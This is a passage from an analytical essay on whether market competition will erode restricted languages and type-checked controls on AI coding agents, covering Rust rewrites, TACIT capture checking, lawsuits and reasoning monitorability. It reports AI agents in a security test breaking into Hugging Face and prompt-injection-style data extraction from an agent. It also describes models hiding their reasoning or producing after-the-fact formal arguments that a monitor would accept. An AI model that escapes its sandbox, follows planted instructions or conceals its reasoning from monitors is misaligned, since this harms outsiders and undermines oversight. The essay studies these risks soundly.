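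The last row matters most for the argument about competition. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub wanted software that programs in six languages could include directly, without the Node.js system that TypeScript needed. TypeScript already prevents most memory errors, so GitHub gained speed from the change but little memory safety. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that the new version ran three to six times as fast in GitHub's tests when it worked as a separate program.

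Bun did move for memory safety, but its developers had commercial reasons to want it. Crashes and leaks drove users away and took up the team's time. After 2,000 builds of the same project, the old version used 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one used 609. The new version also ran 2–5% faster. Prisma, a database company, had suffered from memory leaks in the old version. It tested the new one on the same failures and launched a product on it.

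Bun's team also gave up a safety check on some systems. Zig can check at runtime that a program does not read or write past the end of a list. The team left these checks on for Windows but turned them off for macOS and Linux with the "ReleaseFast" compiler setting. Rust keeps the checks on in its normal release builds, and after the port to Rust, one of them stopped the program before an old mistake could write outside the list. The port restored the checks on all systems and also made Bun faster, which suggests that a restriction lasts better when it comes as part of a faster product.

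The new code still has weak points. Roughly 27,000 of its 780,000 lines are in unsafe blocks, mostly to interact with C and C++ libraries. The port also introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One came from a line of Zig that both added a file to a list and checked the result. The equivalent line of Rust compiled, but release builds never added the file, because Rust removes that kind of check from them along with everything inside it.

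Both accounts come from companies that sell coding agents (Anthropic owns Bun, and GitHub sells Copilot), so a successful rewrite also advertises their products. Companies whose rewrites failed have less reason to write about them. The two cases show that some developers will pay to rewrite their code in a restricted language, but not how common this is.

### Speed, fashion and the way back

Other companies have also switched to Rust. Microsoft changed the runtime of its Copilot Cowork product from Python to Rust while the product was in use (Jaloza, 2026, *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork*). According to *The codex-rs Architecture* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI went from TypeScript to 95.7% Rust in less than a year, partly because the old version required users to install Node.js.

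Armin Ronacher, a programmer with long experience of Rust, gives a less flattering explanation for its popularity in *Fast and Hard Code* (2026). He argues that knowing a language matters much less to a programmer than before, because an agent can write it and can later rewrite the program in another one. People can therefore choose a language for its marketing, and many now want small, fast software. He adds that Zig benefits from the same fashion. Cloudflare has used it to build a Git service, and Vercel has used it to build a coding agent.

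Ronacher's observation weakens the market evidence for restrictions. If companies choose Rust because it is fast, an equally fast but less strict language could attract them too, as Zig already does. Ronacher isn't writing about safety rules, though, and he seems more fascinated than worried.

Cheap rewriting also makes any choice of language easier to reverse. Bun's port cost about 31 cents per line of Zig. If leaving Rust costs a similar amount per line, a company with a million lines could abandon it for around $300,000. The cost of a rewrite used to keep companies in safe languages as well as unsafe ones, and agents have weakened both effects.

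The cost of rewriting an old business system can fall only so far. After a Microsoft engineer advertised the goal of one engineer rewriting a million lines of code in a month, *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* called the suggestion that AI would let a few engineers modernise such systems in months "dangerously naive". That pace is no longer far-fetched, since Bun ported half a million lines in 11 days. But few old business systems have a million automatic checks that work in any language, and without them nobody can tell whether the new version behaves like the old one.

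Customers may also find it hard to see what a restriction has achieved. Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, finished replacing its basic file commands with Rust versions in 2026. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) reports that an audit of the new code led to 44 security advisories, none for a memory error. The faults were mistakes in logic, such as checking a file's location and then acting on it later, when an attacker could have changed it. A customer who counts advisories would see the 44 problems but not the memory errors that the new code avoided.

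Botmonster Tech quotes two leading Linux developers who drew different conclusions about Rust that year. Linus Torvalds objected that Rust "does not fix the logic errors", while Greg Kroah-Hartman estimated that it would have caught 80% of the Linux kernel's past security flaws. Both could be right, since the kernel could have many ordinary memory mistakes and a few serious logic errors.

None of this evidence supports the third premise for delivered code. No case shows a company losing customers because it used Rust. These cases provide almost no evidence about Dafny or Lean, however, since none of the companies moved its products into a language that requires proofs.

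### Laws, lawsuits and common limits

A law could keep a restriction in place by naming a language, as the Ada mandate did, or by requiring evidence that is easier to produce with a restricted language. It could also make companies liable to fines for selling insecure products, as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will from December 2027, or require them to compensate more of the people their systems harm. American advice on memory safety is still voluntary.

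A court may decide who pays when AI agents cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). If the state won, developers would expect to pay for more of the harm their agents do to outsiders, which would give them a reason to use whatever safeguards work, possibly including a compiler that checks each action. But a court judges safeguards after an accident, so developers would have to guess in advance which ones it would accept.

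In another lawsuit, several nonprofits are asking a court to block further development of the most advanced AI models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Such an order would still let companies choose how their existing agents act.

AI companies have also proposed common limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators stationed inside the companies. The legislation would not require any particular language, but an evaluator inside a company could see whether its agents' compiler was switched on.

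OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model's perplexity is the same whether its agent acts through checked Scala or an unrestricted shell. Two companies whose models had reached the limit could therefore still compete by loosening their agents' restrictions. But if a checked language counted as one of the safeguards, a company would need to keep it to pass the limit.

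As of early December 2026, these were proposals and unfinished lawsuits, and none mentioned a programming language. The fourth premise is close to true for now, but it could change more suddenly than the others, because a single judgment or statute would change the incentives for every developer at once.

### Delivered code

Developers face the least pressure to drop a restriction when it covers only finished programs. The agent can still draft in any language, so the loss is small, and the developer gets some of the benefit because there are fewer faults to repair. Google's use of Rust in Android is an example. The benefit may be larger for code that agents write. Jovanović points out that nobody read all 800,000 lines of GitHub's new runtime, so the compiler's checks replace some of the checking that human reviewers used to do.

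Competition is more likely to remove a rule that demands full proofs. The developer pays for specifications and proofs, but customers who try out two products will rarely notice which one has them. Agents may also choose slow algorithms because they are easier to verify, and customers do notice slow software. If proofs about compiled programs, like those from Anthropic's project with Theorem, become cheap, competition could remove the restricted language without removing the guarantee.

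### Actions

A restriction on actions is much easier to drop. Leaving Rust means rewriting a program, but TACIT connects to an agent as an external tool, so a company could remove it by changing a few settings. The company could also loosen the rules gradually while still advertising its agents as type-checked. Each time a task fails because the agent isn't allowed to run some command, an employee could add that command to the permitted list, until most of the agent's work happens in programs that the Scala compiler does not check.

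The temptation to remove the restrictions is stronger for some designs than for others. Agents in the Scala experiments lost little or nothing on customer-service tasks, but agents that had to plan everything in advance lost an average of 21.6 percentage points on industrial maintenance tasks. A rival whose agents complete about 20 more tasks out of every 100 could use that to win customers.

Whether competition removes the restrictions also depends on who would be harmed without them. Odersky and colleagues cite cases in which researchers extracted a user's data through one of Anthropic's services and ran commands unnoticed through the settings of a malicious software project. A company whose own secrets are at risk has good reason to keep the checks. It has less reason when the first victim would be another company, as in the break-in at Hugging Face.

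Anyone adopting TACIT today would also depend on a small set of tools. Odersky and colleagues describe Scala 3 as the only production-ready language that tracks capabilities this way before a program runs. If few companies use capture checking, commercial suppliers may neglect it as they neglected Ada.

### Reasoning

Restrictions on how a model reasons are the most likely to disappear under competition. They interfere with the work itself, and their main benefit, reasoning that people or programs can follow, goes largely to those who want to oversee the model. Mathematics is an exception because Lean gives developers a reliable training signal and lets a model discard false steps early, which developers would want even if nobody cared about safety.

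Reasoning in ordinary English offers a parallel. Models have usually solved hard problems by writing out their reasoning, so people could monitor them without requiring any extra output. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. If this continues, a developer who insists on readable reasoning will be paying for tokens that the model no longer needs. A developer who requires reasoning in a formal language would pay for unneeded tokens too, and the model would also have to satisfy a checker. Requiring formal reasoning would also achieve less, since a model could solve the problem without writing anything and then produce a formal argument that the checker accepts. The checker would establish that the argument is valid, but not that the model had reached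 its answer that way.

### The case for each outcome

Armstrong and colleagues give the clearest argument that competition will remove the restrictions. In their model, each team has an incentive to finish first "by skimping on safety precautions if need be". Teams repeatedly lower their precautions slightly in response to one another, until the race may become very dangerous. However, the model treats precautions abstractly, and the paper does not discuss programming languages. Ronacher considers the choice between languages "much less consequential than it used to be", but he does not discuss restrictions adopted for safety. The full argument combines a general theory of races with separate observations about languages, and neither source makes it in full.

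People who expect restricted languages to last tend to discuss those languages directly. Sumner writes that "compiler errors are a better feedback loop than a style guide", and his team chose Rust for that reason. Nicholas Matsakis, one of Rust's main designers, makes a broader claim in his talk *RIIIR* (Matsakis, 2026). According to its published summary, AI makes Rust the ideal choice for modern production systems because agents spare programmers the difficulty of learning it and the compiler constrains the agents. Both are talking about delivered code, and Matsakis has an obvious interest in Rust's success.

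Odersky and colleagues argue for restricting agents' actions. They expect companies to run hundreds or thousands of agents with little supervision, which would make simple mistakes very likely to cause serious vulnerabilities. They write that "we should rely on contracts that are enforceable through modular reasoning", meaning rules that a compiler can check one piece of code at a time. They say large organisations have already succeeded with a less ambitious version of this approach for human programmers.

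TACIT's developers, who also develop Scala, do not discuss what happens when a rival does without type checks, and they have a stake in the answer. But their argument suggests why a restriction might help a company compete. Few companies would give an agent access to their customers' records with no safeguard at all, so the realistic alternative to a type checker is often a person who approves each risky step. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each request takes 15 seconds, someone spends 50 minutes a day approving them. TACIT's compiler checks a snippet in under a second, so an agent restricted to checked code could be a faster product than one that has to wait for permission.
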